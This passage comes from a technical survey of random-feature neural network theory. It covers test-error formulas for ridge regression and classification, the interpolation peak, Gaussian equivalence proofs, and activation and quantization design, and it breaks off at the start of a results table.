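(2m′ − γm″)(γr² − cτ²)

The first factor is always positive, so the error is lowest at γ = cτ²/r². The activation already contributes cμ⋆²/μ1² to γ. If τ²/r² is larger than μ⋆²/μ1², some explicit penalty λ > 0 lowers the error. Otherwise λ = 0 is best.

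The threshold in terms of the signal-to-noise ratio r²/τ² is therefore μ1²/μ⋆², which is 2.75 for the ReLU and about 13 for tanh. Mei and Montanari state it as a longer expression that seems to involve n/d, but the expression simplifies to this ratio. (Their text describes the two cases correctly, but the inequalities in the displayed proposition are the wrong way round.)

In the example with τ² = 0.5, the ratio is 2, just below the ReLU's threshold. The best explicit penalty, λ = 0.017, lowers the error only from 0.286 to 0.281. With τ² = 0.1, the ratio is 10, and the built-in penalty is already more than three times the ideal one. The network's error is 0.117, while linear ridge regression with the ideal penalty would reach 0.084. In this setting, an infinitely wide random-feature network can at best match a well-tuned linear model.

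### Finite width

At finite width, the first-layer weights are a second source of randomness, and one quadratic equation is no longer enough to predict the error. Mei and Montanari solved this case for ridge regression with inputs and weight vectors drawn uniformly from spheres, in the proportional regime (p/d → ψ1, n/d → ψ2) with fixed λ > 0. The activation can be any weakly differentiable function, provided that neither the function nor its derivative grows faster than exponentially and that the three constants are nonzero.

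Their result starts from two coupled equations for complex functions. At the one point where the error formula uses them, both functions are purely imaginary, so the equations become real. Let ζ = μ1/μ⋆ and s = √(ψ1ψ2λ)/μ⋆. The unknowns are two positive numbers, v₁ and v₂:

v₁ = ψ1 / (s + v₂ + ζ²v₂/(1 + ζ²v₁v₂))

v₂ = ψ2 / (s + v₁ + ζ²v₁/(1 + ζ²v₁v₂))

A computer can solve these in a fraction of a second. (In two of their theorems, Mei and Montanari print ζ as μ1²/μ⋆², but the formulas need μ1/μ⋆.) The remaining steps are arithmetic. Set q = v₁v₂, w = 1 + ζ²q and

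A = ζ²q²(2w + 2ζ² − ζ²w)

D = (ψ1ψ2 − q²)w³ − (ψ1 + ψ2)ζ⁴q²w − A

The factors that multiply r² and τ² are then

B = ψ2w(ψ1 + ζ²q²)/D

V = (q²w³ + ψ1ζ⁴q²w + A)/D

and the test error for a linear target is r²B + τ²V. This is a rearrangement of Mei and Montanari's longer polynomials. The same solution gives the minimum of the training objective, which is the training error plus the penalty:

v₂√(λψ1/ψ2)/μ⋆ · (r²/w + τ²)

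### The peak at p = n

As the penalty shrinks to zero, the formulas become much simpler, and the surrogate explains their form. Suppose first that p > n, so the network interpolates. In the surrogate, each feature takes jointly Gaussian values across the inputs, with covariance given by K̃. Its value at a new input is then the sum of a part that its values at the training inputs determine and an independent remainder. The determined part reproduces the prediction of the infinitely wide network. The remainder has some variance v, and it adds an error of v·yᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹y, where Φ is the feature matrix. For Gaussian features the mean of (ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹ is K̃⁻¹/(p − n − 1), which blows up as p approaches n. For isotropic inputs the total is

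test error = r²[γ²m′ + γm·n/(p − n)] + τ²[c(m − γm′) + n/(p − n)]

where γ, m and m′ have their infinite-width values. In the worked example γm = 0.228.

Now suppose that p < n, so the problem is ordinary least squares on p features. No combination of these features reproduces the target exactly. Let b be the share of r² that they miss. This part acts like additional label noise, and the standard least-squares formula gives

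test error = r²b·n/(n − p) + τ²p/(n − p)

The value of b is γm again, computed with p in place of n. At p = n/2 in the example, b is 0.448.

The table lists the resulting errors for the ReLU with n = 2d and a vanishing penalty. The last column uses r² = 1 and τ² = 0.5, so predicting zero for every input would give an error of 1.

| p/n | Factor on r² | Factor on τ² | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
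| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| 0.9 | 2.56 | 9.00 | 7.06 |
| 1.1 | 2.36 | 10.42 | 7.57 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1.42 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| infinite | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

Both factors diverge at p = n, whereas in linear regression with a linear target only the variance does. Beyond the peak both factors fall steadily, which Mei and Montanari proved for all values of μ1/μ⋆ and n/d. But they fall slowly. In this example, a network with twice as many features as samples is still no better than predicting zero, and one with ten times as many still has an error about 28% above the infinite-width value.

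These figures are limits as λ → 0 after the dimensions have gone to infinity. Mei and Montanari conjecture that the smallest-norm interpolating solution has the same error, but their theorem does not prove it.

An explicit penalty has its largest effect at the peak. Solving the equations above at p = n gives a test error of 3.18 for λ = 0.001, 1.09 for λ = 0.01 and 0.58 for λ = 0.1. The best λ is near 0.15, with an error of 0.57. Very wide networks need almost no explicit penalty in this example, so a λ tuned at one width can be a poor choice at another.

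Mei and Montanari also tracked the size of the output weights across the peak, in simulations with d = 100, n = 300 and λ = 0.001. The quantity (p/d)‖a‖² rose until p = n, then fell and levelled off, while the training objective decreased throughout.

### Nonlinear targets

Most targets are not linear. Write the target as a constant plus ⟨β, x⟩ plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with every coordinate of x, and let F² be the variance of the remainder. Mei and Montanari proved that the test error is then

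r²B + (τ² + F²)V + F²

The factors B and V are the same as before. The model can neither distinguish the remainder from noise nor predict it, so the remainder acts as extra label noise in training and adds F² to the error at test time.

To extend the worked example, take the target f(x) = x₁ + (x₁² − 1)/2 with no label noise. For Gaussian inputs, the linear part has r² = 1 and the quadratic part has variance 0.5. The infinitely wide ReLU network then has a test error of

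0.074 + 0.5 × 0.424 + 0.5 = 0.786

The best linear predictor would have an error of 0.5. Widening the network cannot bring its error below that, and neither can adding data as long as n stays proportional to d. The choice of penalty also changes, because the relevant signal-to-noise ratio is now r²/(τ² + F²). This ratio equals 2 here, so a small explicit penalty helps even though the labels are noiseless.

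The theorem treats the remainder as a random function with no preferred direction, such as a quadratic form with independent Gaussian coefficients. The target x₁ + (x₁² − 1)/2 doesn't fit this assumption because it depends on a single coordinate. Mei and Montanari tested it in simulations with n = 300 and d = 100, alongside x₁ + x₁x₂/√2 and a linear target with noise variance 0.5. The formula gives the same test error for all three when the noise variance is included. The simulated errors were very close to one another, and the authors suggest that the result holds for fixed nonlinear targets in general.

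The network cannot learn the remainder because a general quadratic function of d variables has about d²/2 coefficients, far more than a sample of size proportional to d can determine. *Learning features with two-layer neural networks, one step at a time* (Loureiro, 2024) states that, for isotropic data with n and p proportional to d, a random-feature model learns at best the linear part of its target. The network's nonlinearity therefore does not help it fit a nonlinear target in this regime.

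### How block matrices make products solvable

The proof of the finite-width formulas has to deal with products of dependent random matrices. Let Φ be the feature matrix and R = (ΦᵀΦ + nλI)⁻¹, with λ here the weight on ‖a‖² itself. Up to scaling, one of the terms in the test error is

tr[R(μ1²WWᵀ + μ⋆²I)RΦᵀXXᵀΦ]

Every factor depends on X, W or both, so one cannot average them separately. The singular values of Φ, which Pennington and Worah had computed, do not determine the trace, because it also depends on the singular vectors.

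The block-matrix technique, also called linearization or the linear pencil method, replaces such a product by the inverse of one larger matrix. (This use of "linearization" has nothing to do with approximating the activation.) A small example is the matrix

L = [δI, Φ; Φᵀ, −I]

where the semicolon separates the two rows of blocks and δ = nλ. Block inversion shows that the upper left block of L⁻¹ is (ΦΦᵀ + δI)⁻¹ and that the upper right block is (ΦΦᵀ + δI)⁻¹Φ. The first of these contains a product of Φ with its transpose inside an inverse, but L itself contains Φ only to the first power. Its entries have simple correlations, which makes the removal argument for the Marčenko–Pastur equation usable again.

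Mei and Montanari use a block matrix with five adjustable parameters. Its diagonal blocks contain multiples of I, WWᵀ and XXᵀ, and its off-diagonal blocks contain the features and their linear part. Differentiating the logarithm of its determinant once gives a trace with one inverse, and differentiating again gives a trace with two, so all the terms of the test error are derivatives of the log-determinant. To calculate it, they remove one feature or one input from the matrix and split each remaining vector into a part along the removed one and a part perpendicular to it. This yields fixed-point equations for the trace of the inverse, which they integrate to recover the log-determinant.

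Hastie and colleagues had used a simpler block matrix for random features, but it gave only the variance, and only as λ → 0. Computing the bias, and therefore how width and penalty affect the error for a real target, required the larger matrix.

### Predictions for a given dataset

Mei and Montanari's formulas assume inputs with no structure. Latourelle-Vigeant and Paquette (2023), in *Dyson Equation for Correlated Linearizations and Test Error of Random Features Regression*, instead hold the training and test data fixed and treat only the weights as random. They look for a non-random matrix M that approximates L⁻¹ and obtain it from the Dyson equation. In its basic form, this reads

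(E[L] − S(M))M = I, where S(M) = E[(L − E[L])M(L − E[L])]

The term S(M) accounts for the average effect of the random fluctuations of L. For the two-block matrix above, suppose that the features have mean zero over the random weights, and let K be their kernel matrix on the training data. After dropping negligible terms, the equation reduces to a matrix formula and one unknown number α:

M₁₁ = (δI − αpK)⁻¹, where α = −1/(1 + tr(KM₁₁))

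α lies between −1 and 0 and can be found by simple iteration. Latourelle-Vigeant and Paquette add blocks for the test data so that the inverse also contains the matrix that maps training labels to test predictions. Their main technical contribution is a proof that the Dyson equation has a unique solution even when the blocks of L are correlated and the spectral parameter z appears in only one of them. The solution's stability under small changes must be checked separately for each application, and they checked it for random features.

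The resulting test error has two parts. One is the error of kernel ridge regression with kernel pK and a larger penalty, −δ/α in place of δ. The other is an added variance from the random weights. The larger penalty can also be written as

δ_eff = δ/(1 − k/p), where k = tr[pK(pK + δ_eff·I)⁻¹]

k measures how many directions of the data the model effectively fits. If p < n, then k approaches p as δ shrinks, and δ_eff stays positive, so a narrow network has a penalty even when the user sets none. If p > n, δ_eff vanishes along with δ, leaving only the penalty μ⋆² inside K. The added variance diverges at p = n. Liao and Mahoney, who give equivalent formulas from earlier work, note that this happens for any activation and any data, unless the test set is too similar to the training set.

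Latourelle-Vigeant and Paquette's theorem allows arbitrary labels and does not assume a distribution for the inputs. It requires a Lipschitz activation, meaning one with bounded slope, and bounded norms for the data and feature matrices. Its formula uses the nonlinear kernel K of the actual data, which the user has to compute. The linear surrogate replaces K with K̃ in the formula. This approximation is separate from the theorem and requires the inputs to be nearly perpendicular and of nearly equal length.

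## Extending the prediction to classification and other losses

The ridge formulas start from a closed-form solution, which most classifiers lack. With labels y = ±1, a classifier predicts the sign of the network's output s = aᵀσ(Wx), the score. Training usually minimizes the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−ys)) or the hinge loss max(0, 1 − ys), the loss behind support vector machines. With a general loss ℓ, the objective is

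(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(sᵢ; yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖a‖²

and the gradient vanishes at the minimum:

λâ = −(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ′(sᵢ; yᵢ)·σ(Wxᵢ)

Here ℓ′ is the derivative with respect to the score. For the squared loss ½(y − s)², ℓ′ is s − y, so the equation is linear in â and the resolvent gives the solution. For the logistic loss, ℓ′ is nonlinear in the score, so the equation is nonlinear in â. Near its minimum, the logistic objective resembles a ridge problem in which each example has its own weight, which depends on the labels and the solution. Hu and Lu point out that the errors are then no longer simple functions of the singular values and singular vectors of the feature matrix. Proving that the network and its surrogate have matching spectra therefore does not show that their classification errors match.

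The problem has two parts. One is to calculate the error when the features are Gaussian, and the other is to prove that Gaussian features can replace the network's.

### The scalar unknowns

Take a single-index target, a label that depends on the input only through its projection ⟨β, x⟩ on one direction. An example is y = sign(⟨β, x⟩) with ‖β‖ = 1. On a fresh input, the surrogate's score is

s = μ0 Σⱼ âⱼ + μ1⟨Wᵀâ, x⟩ + μ⋆⟨â, z⟩

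Once training has fixed â, this score and ⟨β, x⟩ are jointly Gaussian, so a few numbers determine the test error.

| Unknown | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m = ⟨Wᵀâ, β⟩ | How well the linear part of the network lines up with the target |
| q_s = ‖Wᵀâ‖² | The size of that linear part |
| q_w = ‖â‖² | The size of the output weights, which sets the amount of noise |
| Σⱼ âⱼ | The average score, needed only if μ0 is not zero |

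The covariance between the score and ⟨β, x⟩ is M = μ1m, and the variance of the score is Q = μ1²q_s + μ⋆²q_w. When the average score is zero, the share of misclassified inputs is

(1/π) arccos(M/√Q)

because two Gaussian variables with mean zero and correlation ρ have opposite signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π. Doubling every output weight leaves this error unchanged.

A classifier can also be trained with the squared loss, and the ridge formulas then give M and Q. The label sign(⟨β, x⟩) is the sum of a linear part, √(2/π)⟨β, x⟩, with variance 0.64, and a remainder with variance 0.36 that acts as noise. For the infinitely wide, centred ReLU network of the previous section, with n = 2d and no explicit penalty, M is 0.616 and Q is 0.547. The correlation is then 0.832 and the classification error is 18.7%. The best explicit penalty lowers the error only to 18.6%.

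### How an example changes its own score

Other losses need one more quantity. Let s₋ be the score that an example would get from weights trained without it. Adding the example to the training set pulls its score to a new value, the number t that minimizes

ℓ(t; y) + (t − s₋)²/(2V)

The first term decreases as the fit to this label improves. The second penalizes moving the weights away from the values fitted to the other examples, and V measures how easily the weights move. In high dimensions, V is nearly the same for every example. The minimum of this expression, as a function of s₋, is the Moreau envelope of the loss.

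For the squared loss, the residual shrinks from y − s₋ to (y − s₋)/(1 + V), where 1 + V is the same denominator that the Sherman–Morrison formula produced for ridge regression. For the hinge loss with y = 1, a score above 1 does not change, a score below 1 − V rises by V, and any score in between moves to 1. With V = 0.5, 0.2 becomes 0.7, 0.8 becomes 1, and 1.3 stays the same. For the logistic loss, t has no such formula, but a computer finds it in a few steps.

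### The replica method

Gerace, Loureiro and colleagues (2020), in *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model*, calculated the unknowns with the replica method from statistical physics. They gave every weight vector a a probability proportional to exp(−b × objective). As b grows, this distribution concentrates on the minimizer â. The information they needed is in the average of log Z over random training sets, where Z is the constant that normalizes the distribution. The logarithm makes this average hard to compute directly, so the method uses the identity

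E[log Z] = lim (E[Zʳ] − 1)/r as r → 0

For a whole number r, Zʳ describes r copies of the model trained on the same data, and its average is tractable. When the scores of all the copies and ⟨β, x⟩ are jointly Gaussian, the average becomes an integral over m, q_s, q_w and a few similar numbers. The integrand is an exponential of p times a function, so its maximum dominates the integral when p is large. The last step is to treat r as a real number and let it go to zero.

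This gives a set of equations that a computer can solve by repeated substitution. Let g = (t − s₋)/V denote the pull on the score. The loss enters the equations only through three averages over a single example, which are those of g², the slope of g as a function of s₋, and the product of g with the part of ⟨β, x⟩ that s₋ does not predict. Everything else in the equations comes from λ, the dimension ratios, the activation's constants and the eigenvalues of WᵀW.

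Nobody has justified every step of the replica method in general, and Gerace and colleagues presented their formula as a conjecture for convex losses. Non-convex losses may need a more complicated version. Their simulations with sign features and logistic loss, at d = 200 and n = 600, agreed closely with the formula.

### The Gaussian min-max theorem

Dhifallah and Lu (2020), in *A Precise Performance Analysis of Learning with Random Features*, reached the answer for Gaussian features by a rigorous route. A convex function is the maximum of its tangent lines, so they could rewrite training as a minimum over the weights a and a maximum over a vector u with one entry per example. The random matrix B of Gaussian features then appears only in the product uᵀBa:

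min over a, max over u, of uᵀBa + ψ(a, u)

The convex Gaussian min-max theorem compares this problem with a simpler one:

min over a, max over u, of ‖u‖⟨g, a⟩ + ‖a‖⟨h, u⟩ + ψ(a, u)

where g and h are independent standard Gaussian vectors. With n = 600 and p = 900, the matrix has 540,000 random entries and the two vectors together have 1,500. If A is the optimal value of the original problem and A′ that of the simpler one, then for any number c and any t > 0

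P(|A − c| > t) ≤ 2P(|A′ − c| > t)

So if the simpler problem's value settles at c, the original's does too. The theorem requires a and u to range over bounded, closed, convex sets, and ψ to be continuous, convex in a, concave in u and independent of B. Gordon's earlier comparison theorem doesn't need the convexity conditions, but it bounds the original problem's value from only one side. *Random Features Model with General Convex Regularization* (2022) applies both theorems to penalties other than ridge.

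Dhifallah and Lu optimized the directions of a and u by hand in the simpler problem, which left four scalars: the alignment with the target, the standard deviation of the rest of the score, the sum of the output weights, and an auxiliary variable that determines V. The loss enters through the average of its Moreau envelope. Their result confirmed the replica formula of Gerace and colleagues for the Gaussian model. According to *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues, 2026), random matrix theory and an algorithmic approach called approximate message passing also lead to essentially the same equations when the data are Gaussian.

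However, the 2020 analysis still relied on a conjecture that Gaussian features give the same errors as the network itself. Its simulations supported the conjecture even for the hinge loss and the absolute error |1 − ys| with step-function features, although neither loss meets the paper's convexity conditions for an activation that is not odd. At d = 200 and n = 600, with 5% of the labels flipped, theory and simulation matched, and the hinge loss had a lower test error and a lower peak than the absolute error.

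*On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (Dhifallah and Lu, 2021) extended the conjecture to squared-loss training on k noisy copies of each input. The nonlinear remainders at two copies of the same input are correlated, so the surrogate needs one noise vector shared by all copies of an input and a separate one for each copy. Using this surrogate, Dhifallah and Lu found that a large k has the same effect as changing the activation and adding a penalty of the form aᵀ(c₁WWᵀ + c₂I)a. This penalty measures how much the injected noise makes the predictions fluctuate. The interpolation peak also moves from p = n to p = kn.

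### What the formulas predict for classifiers

With logistic loss and a very small penalty, the test error peaks where the training data become linearly separable, meaning that some output weights classify every training example correctly. Beyond this point, scaling up the weights drives the training loss to zero. Separating examples by sign is easier than matching n exact values, so the peak comes before p = n. By Cover's result, the peak is at p = n/2 when the features behave like independent random numbers, as they do when d is much larger than n. With more samples per dimension, the correlations between features and labels make separation easier still. At n = 3d with sign features, Dhifallah and Lu found the peak near p = 0.4n.

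Gerace and colleagues compared the logistic and squared losses on the same task. The logistic loss had the lower test error at nearly every width, except near the width where its test error peaked. For very wide networks with the best penalty, the difference was only about one percentage point.

They also replaced the Gaussian first-layer weights with orthogonal ones. The formulas depend on W only through the eigenvalues of WᵀW, so a random orthogonal matrix and a fast deterministic transform with the same eigenvalues have the same predicted error. Simulations with Hadamard and cosine-transform matrices at d = 256 agreed with this prediction. Orthogonal weights always gave a lower error than Gaussian ones and separated the data with fewer features.

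### Hu and Lu's theorem

Gaussian equivalence had support from simulations and from the ridge case, but for other losses it remained a conjecture until Hu and Lu proved it under the following assumptions:

- The inputs are independent standard Gaussian vectors, and n, d and p grow in proportion. (If n grows like d², the equivalence can fail.)
- The target is single-index and grows no faster than a polynomial.
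- The loss is convex, nonnegative and three times differentiable in the score, with mild growth conditions. The squared and logistic losses qualify.
- The penalty is a sum over the output weights, strongly convex, with a bounded third derivative.
- The activation is odd, and its first three derivatives are bounded.
- The entries of W are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1/d.

Let T be the minimum of the network's training objective, summed over the examples and divided by p, and T̃ the same quantity for the surrogate. For every constant c, every ε between 0 and 1, and p ≥ 1/ε²,

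P(|T − c| ≥ 2ε) ≤ P(|T̃ − c| ≥ ε) + polylog(p)/(ε√p)

where polylog(p) stands for some power of log p times a constant. The same inequality holds with T and T̃ exchanged. If either quantity converges to c, so does the other.

The rate is slower in practice than 1/√p suggests because of the logarithmic factor. At p = 10,000, √p is 100 but (log p)² is 85, and the theorem does not specify the power of the logarithm or the constant. For the test error, Hu and Lu proved convergence without stating an overall rate. The theorem therefore cannot explain why the two models agree so well at d = 200 in the earlier simulations. The theoretical curves in those simulations came from Dhifallah and Lu's formulas, so the experiments tested the equivalence and the min-max calculation together.

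### Replacing one sample at a time

If the output weights are fixed, the score is a sum of many weakly dependent features, so the central limit theorem makes equivalence plausible. Training complicates this argument because the weights then depend on the data and differ between the two models. Hu and Lu handled this with Lindeberg's method, which changes one model into the other in small steps.

The argument uses a chain of n + 1 training problems. In problem k, the first k examples have surrogate features and the rest have network features, so problem 0 uses only network features and problem n uses only surrogate features. Neighboring problems differ in one example. The number of steps is about the number of features, p, so to keep the total error at order 1/√p, each step may change the expected value of a smooth function of T by only about p^(−3/2), up to logarithms.

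To compare problems k − 1 and k, Hu and Lu removed example k from both. What remains is the same problem with the same solution â₋ₖ, which is independent of the missing example. Putting the example back raises the minimum by approximately the Moreau envelope from above, evaluated at s₋ = â₋ₖᵀφ, where φ is the example's feature vector. The value of V is

V = φᵀH⁻¹φ/n

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the remaining objective. V concentrates around the same value for both kinds of features because their covariances nearly match.

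Only the joint distribution of s₋ and the label can now differ between the two problems. Since â₋ₖ is independent of φ, a central limit theorem implies that the pair (s₋, ⟨β, x⟩) is close to Gaussian, with the same covariance in both problems. The resulting difference is of order 1/√p, and dividing by p gives the required p^(−3/2).

The Gaussian approximation relies on leaving the example out of training. Hu and Lu plotted the scores of training examples under the fully trained weights, for tanh features and logistic loss with d = 600, p = 900 and n = 1,800. The histograms were visibly non-Gaussian, and more so for smaller penalties. Training on an example shifts its score, and for losses other than the squared loss this shift distorts the shape of the distribution.

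The central limit theorem also requires that no single output weight dominate. If only one weight were nonzero, the score would be a multiple of one tanh feature, which is bounded and so not Gaussian. Proving that all the trained weights stay within a logarithmic factor of their typical size was one of the harder parts of the argument. The rows of W must be nearly perpendicular to one another and to β, as random Gaussian rows are with high probability.

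Equal training objectives do not by themselves imply equal test errors. To get from one to the other, Hu and Lu added two small terms to the objective:

τ₁ × (variance of the score) + τ₂ × (covariance of the score with ⟨β, x⟩)

At τ₁ = τ₂ = 0, the derivative of the minimum with respect to τ₁ is the variance of the trained model's score, and the derivative with respect to τ₂ is the covariance. The theorem also covers the modified objectives, so these derivatives agree in the limit, and therefore so do Q and M. This step also assumes that the surrogate's limiting objective exists and is differentiable at zero. Applying the central limit theorem once more, to a fresh input, gives the test error in terms of Q and M.

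### Assumptions that only the proof needed

Hu and Lu describe the odd activation as a limitation of their method. An odd activation gives the features mean zero, which simplifies the argument, but their simulation also shows equivalence with ReLU, which is not odd. They suggest fixing the sum of the output weights, proving equivalence for each value of that sum, and then minimizing over it. This approach still needs a proof that holds for all values at once.

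The hinge loss has a kink, so the theorem does not cover it directly. One can replace the loss with a smooth function that differs from it by at most a multiple of δ, and let δ shrink slowly as p grows. Hu and Lu show that this would work, although the rate would be slower.

Most of the proof also doesn't require the first-layer weights to be Gaussian. Extending it to independent weights with similarly light tails would take only some extra work. Most steps even hold for a fixed W with nearly perpendicular rows and a moderate operator norm. Only the bound on the largest output weight uses the randomness of W, and Hu and Lu leave extending that bound to fixed matrices as an open problem.

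### Generalizations and their common condition

Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues (2020), in *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*, had already proved a central limit theorem of this type for given weight matrices. The activation need not be odd, and a bounded slope is enough, so the theorem covers the ReLU. It also handles several scores and several target directions at once. The bound on the distance from a Gaussian distribution can be calculated for any particular W and a. It depends on the inner products between the rows of W, the activation's first three Hermite coefficients, and how the output weights align with the most correlated features.

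That theorem treats the output weights as fixed. Goldt and colleagues conjectured that the same Gaussian description holds for trained weights, and for inputs from a deep generative network. They supported the conjecture with experiments on image generators. They also applied it to networks with a few hidden units in which every layer is trained, provided each training step uses a fresh example.

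In 2022 Montanari and Saeed replaced assumptions about W and the activation with a condition on the features themselves. As Yaakoubi and colleagues describe it, the condition involves a set S of directions in feature space. Let φ be the feature vector and G a Gaussian vector with the same mean and covariance. For every bounded function f with bounded slope, the largest value over directions u in S of

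|E[f(⟨u, φ⟩)] − E[f(⟨u, G⟩)]|

must tend to zero, and the direction of the trained weights â/‖â‖ must lie in S with high probability. Training and test errors then agree with those of the Gaussian model.

All of these proofs require the features to look Gaussian along the direction that the learner picks. The features don't have to look Gaussian along every direction, and a single ReLU feature never does. In Hu and Lu's proof, S consists of directions in which no feature dominates. The condition can fail when training aligns the weights with structure in the data, such as the line between two clusters.

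For the squared loss, the condition is stricter than necessary. The pull g = (y − s₋)/(1 + V) is linear in the score, so the averages in the replica equations depend only on means, variances and covariances, and so does the squared test error. For other losses, these averages depend on the whole distribution of the score. Yaakoubi and colleagues show this in a regression on two-humped, non-Gaussian inputs. With squared loss, a Gaussian model with matching moments predicted the test error correctly even though the score was not Gaussian. The prediction failed once they mixed some absolute error into the loss.

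## Choosing an activation, a precision or a width with the surrogate

Only μ0, μ1 and μ⋆ matter for unstructured inputs in the proportional regime, so a designer can choose these three numbers first and then use any activation function that has them, such as one that is fast to compute. Similar formulas predict the best width for a task. Researchers have tested these ideas mainly on networks whose hidden weights stay random.

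### Optimizing the coefficients

The activation matters most when there is no explicit penalty. In the ridge example with n = 2d, the infinitely wide ReLU network has a predicted test error of 0.117 with noise variance 0.1 and 0.286 with noise variance 0.5. With tanh, these errors are 0.085 and about 0.40. Tanh has a weaker built-in penalty, which helps only when the labels are fairly clean.

Demir and Doğan (2023), in *Optimal Nonlinearities Improve Generalization Performance of Random Features*, searched for the best constants numerically. For each pair (μ1, μ⋆) on a grid, they trained the surrogate and measured its test error. They kept the best pair and set μ0 so that the model had the right average output. Then they built two activations with these constants:

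σ(t) = μ0 + μ1t + μ⋆(t² − 1)/√2

σ(t) = μ0 + μ1t + μ⋆(|t| − √(2/π))/√(1 − 2/π)

The second is piecewise linear and includes the ReLU as a special case. *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) points out that if μ0 = 0 and the model has no separate intercept, the trained network can produce only functions with mean zero.

In a synthetic regression task with d = 400, n = 1,200 and λ = 0.01, the two optimized activations had equal errors, as the theory predicts. At every width, their test errors were lower than those of the ReLU and softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU. In a classification task with λ = 0.0001, the error of the ReLU and softplus peaked steeply at p = n, while that of the optimized activations fell steadily with width.

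Demir and Doğan also classified CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes and automobiles, with 4,000 training images. Raw images do not meet the theory's assumptions, so Demir and Doğan first passed the images through a normalizing flow, an invertible network that maps them to roughly Gaussian vectors. They chose the constants using 1,000 validation images, and the optimized activations again had lower test errors than the ReLU and softplus. However, the method needs a good normalizing flow for the data, and one may not exist.

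Much of this gain may come from regularization, because Demir and Doğan compared the activations at a fixed λ. For ridge regression with an infinitely wide network, tuning the activation has the same effect as tuning λ, except that tuning λ cannot lower the effective penalty γ below the activation's built-in value.

*Optimal Activation Functions for the Random Features Regression Model* (Wang and Bento, 2022) derived the optimal constants in closed form and compared the resulting activation with a ReLU that had a tuned penalty. The objective can combine the test error with the network's sensitivity to changes in its input. In an infinitely wide example with noisy labels, both approaches reached 0.512. With cleaner labels, the optimal activation reached 0.0217 and the tuned ReLU 0.0220. The difference became clear only when the labels were cleaner still.

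Wang and Bento found that a linear activation is optimal in several settings. With a vanishing penalty and fewer features than samples, it always gives the lowest test error. If the target is linear and noiseless and n is larger than d, this error is zero for every width p ≥ d, so there is no peak at p = n. Random features learn only the linear part of a target in this regime, so these results don't support using linear activations in networks that learn nonlinear functions. Wang and Bento left networks with a trained first layer to future work.

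### Ternary features

Matching constants can also reduce the computation that features require. In *Random matrices in service of ML footprint*, Tiomoko Ali, Liao and Couillet (2021) studied the kernel matrix for a mixture of Gaussian classes. They proved that its limiting form does not depend on the distribution of the first-layer weights, as long as these are independent with mean zero, variance one and a bounded fourth moment. The activation affects this limit only through three constants: μ1², which weights the differences between class means; μ2², which weights the differences between covariances; and μ⋆².

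They therefore used weights with only three values, zero and plus or minus a constant, and an activation with three values as well. It equals −1 below a threshold s₋, +1 above a threshold s₊ and 0 in between. For inputs of unit variance, the thresholds that match μ1 and μ2 solve

φ(s₋) + φ(s₊) = μ1 and s₋φ(s₋) + s₊φ(s₊) = √2·μ2

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. (The equations that Tiomoko Ali and colleagues print differ from these. At s₋ = s₊ = 0, where the activation is the sign function, they give μ1² = 4/π², but the paper's own table correctly has 2/π.) For the ReLU, the solution is s₋ ≈ 0.54 and s₊ ≈ 1.38.

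Two thresholds cannot also match μ⋆². The ternary version of the ReLU has μ⋆² ≈ 0.155, compared with 0.091 for the ReLU itself, so its built-in penalty is larger. In the infinitely wide example above, switching to the ternary version barely changes the predicted error when the noise variance is 0.5 (from 0.286 to 0.283), but raises it from 0.117 to 0.163 when the variance is 0.1. Lowering the explicit penalty λ can offset the difference, but only if the original model had one.

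Ternary features require no multiplications, and if 90% of the weights are zero, they require only a tenth of the additions. Tiomoko Ali and colleagues also report a 32-fold reduction in storage compared with 32-bit features. This assumes one bit per feature, but a simple encoding of three values takes two bits, which makes the reduction 16-fold.

On images of the handwritten digits 7 and 9, with 1,024 training samples and 50,000 features, ternary features with 90% zero weights had almost the same ridge regression error as random Fourier features, a standard full-precision method. The gap was larger with 512 features. The theorem guarantees a match only when there are many features, because it concerns the kernel averaged over the random weights. On the Cov-Type dataset, with 418,000 training samples, logistic regression on ternary features was about as accurate as on 8-bit Fourier features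 and, by the one-bit count, used an eighth of the memory. The method worked on Cov-Type even though the dataset has only 54 input dimensions, which is well outside the theorem's regime.

Akhtiamov, Ghane and Hassibi (2025) proved in *One-Bit Quantization for Random Features Models* that replacing every hidden weight by its sign, suitably scaled, leaves the limiting test error of a random-feature network unchanged, even with several hidden layers. This reduces the memory for the weights almost 32-fold, and in their experiments it made wide networks nearly four times faster. The proof requires an odd activation, more output weights than samples and a full-precision output layer. It also assumes that the labels are a linear function of the network's own last-layer features, so it does not cover an arbitrary target. Rounding Gaussian random weights to their scaled signs preserves their mean and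 variance, but rounding could destroy the learned structure in trained weights.

### Compressing several layers

Gu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *"Lossless" Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, extended the matching to deep, fully connected networks. For each layer, starting from the first, they calculated three coefficients of the original network's kernel, one for the linear term and two for the terms that carry covariance information. They then chose the height and thresholds of a step-shaped activation to reproduce these coefficients. They used more steps in the last hidden layer to match the overall scale too. The 2024 version corrects an algebraic mistake in the 2022 conference paper that affected the coefficients of the neural tangent kernel.

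Gu and colleagues tested networks with three hidden layers on MNIST digits and on features that a trained convolutional network had extracted from CIFAR-10 images. With up to 90% of the weights set to zero, the compressed networks used up to 1,000 times less memory, with what they call minimal performance loss. The loss almost vanished when they kept full-precision activations. Setting 80% of the weights to zero without matching coefficients reduced accuracy much more.

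The compression is lossless only for the limiting kernel. The method draws new random hidden weights and trains a final classification layer on top, so it does not compress a network's learned features. The theory also assumes Gaussian mixture data. The operator-norm distance between the kernel matrix and its predicted form was 0.15 on such data but 6.86 on MNIST, though the eigenvalues and main eigenvectors still matched closely.

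Gu and colleagues also measured how accuracy depends on the activation when all three hidden layers use the same one. The table shows how accuracy can be affected if an activation that takes less compute does not preserve the coefficients that a task needs.

| Activation | Accuracy on MNIST digits 6 and 8 | Accuracy on Gaussian classes that differ only in covariance |
|---|---|---|
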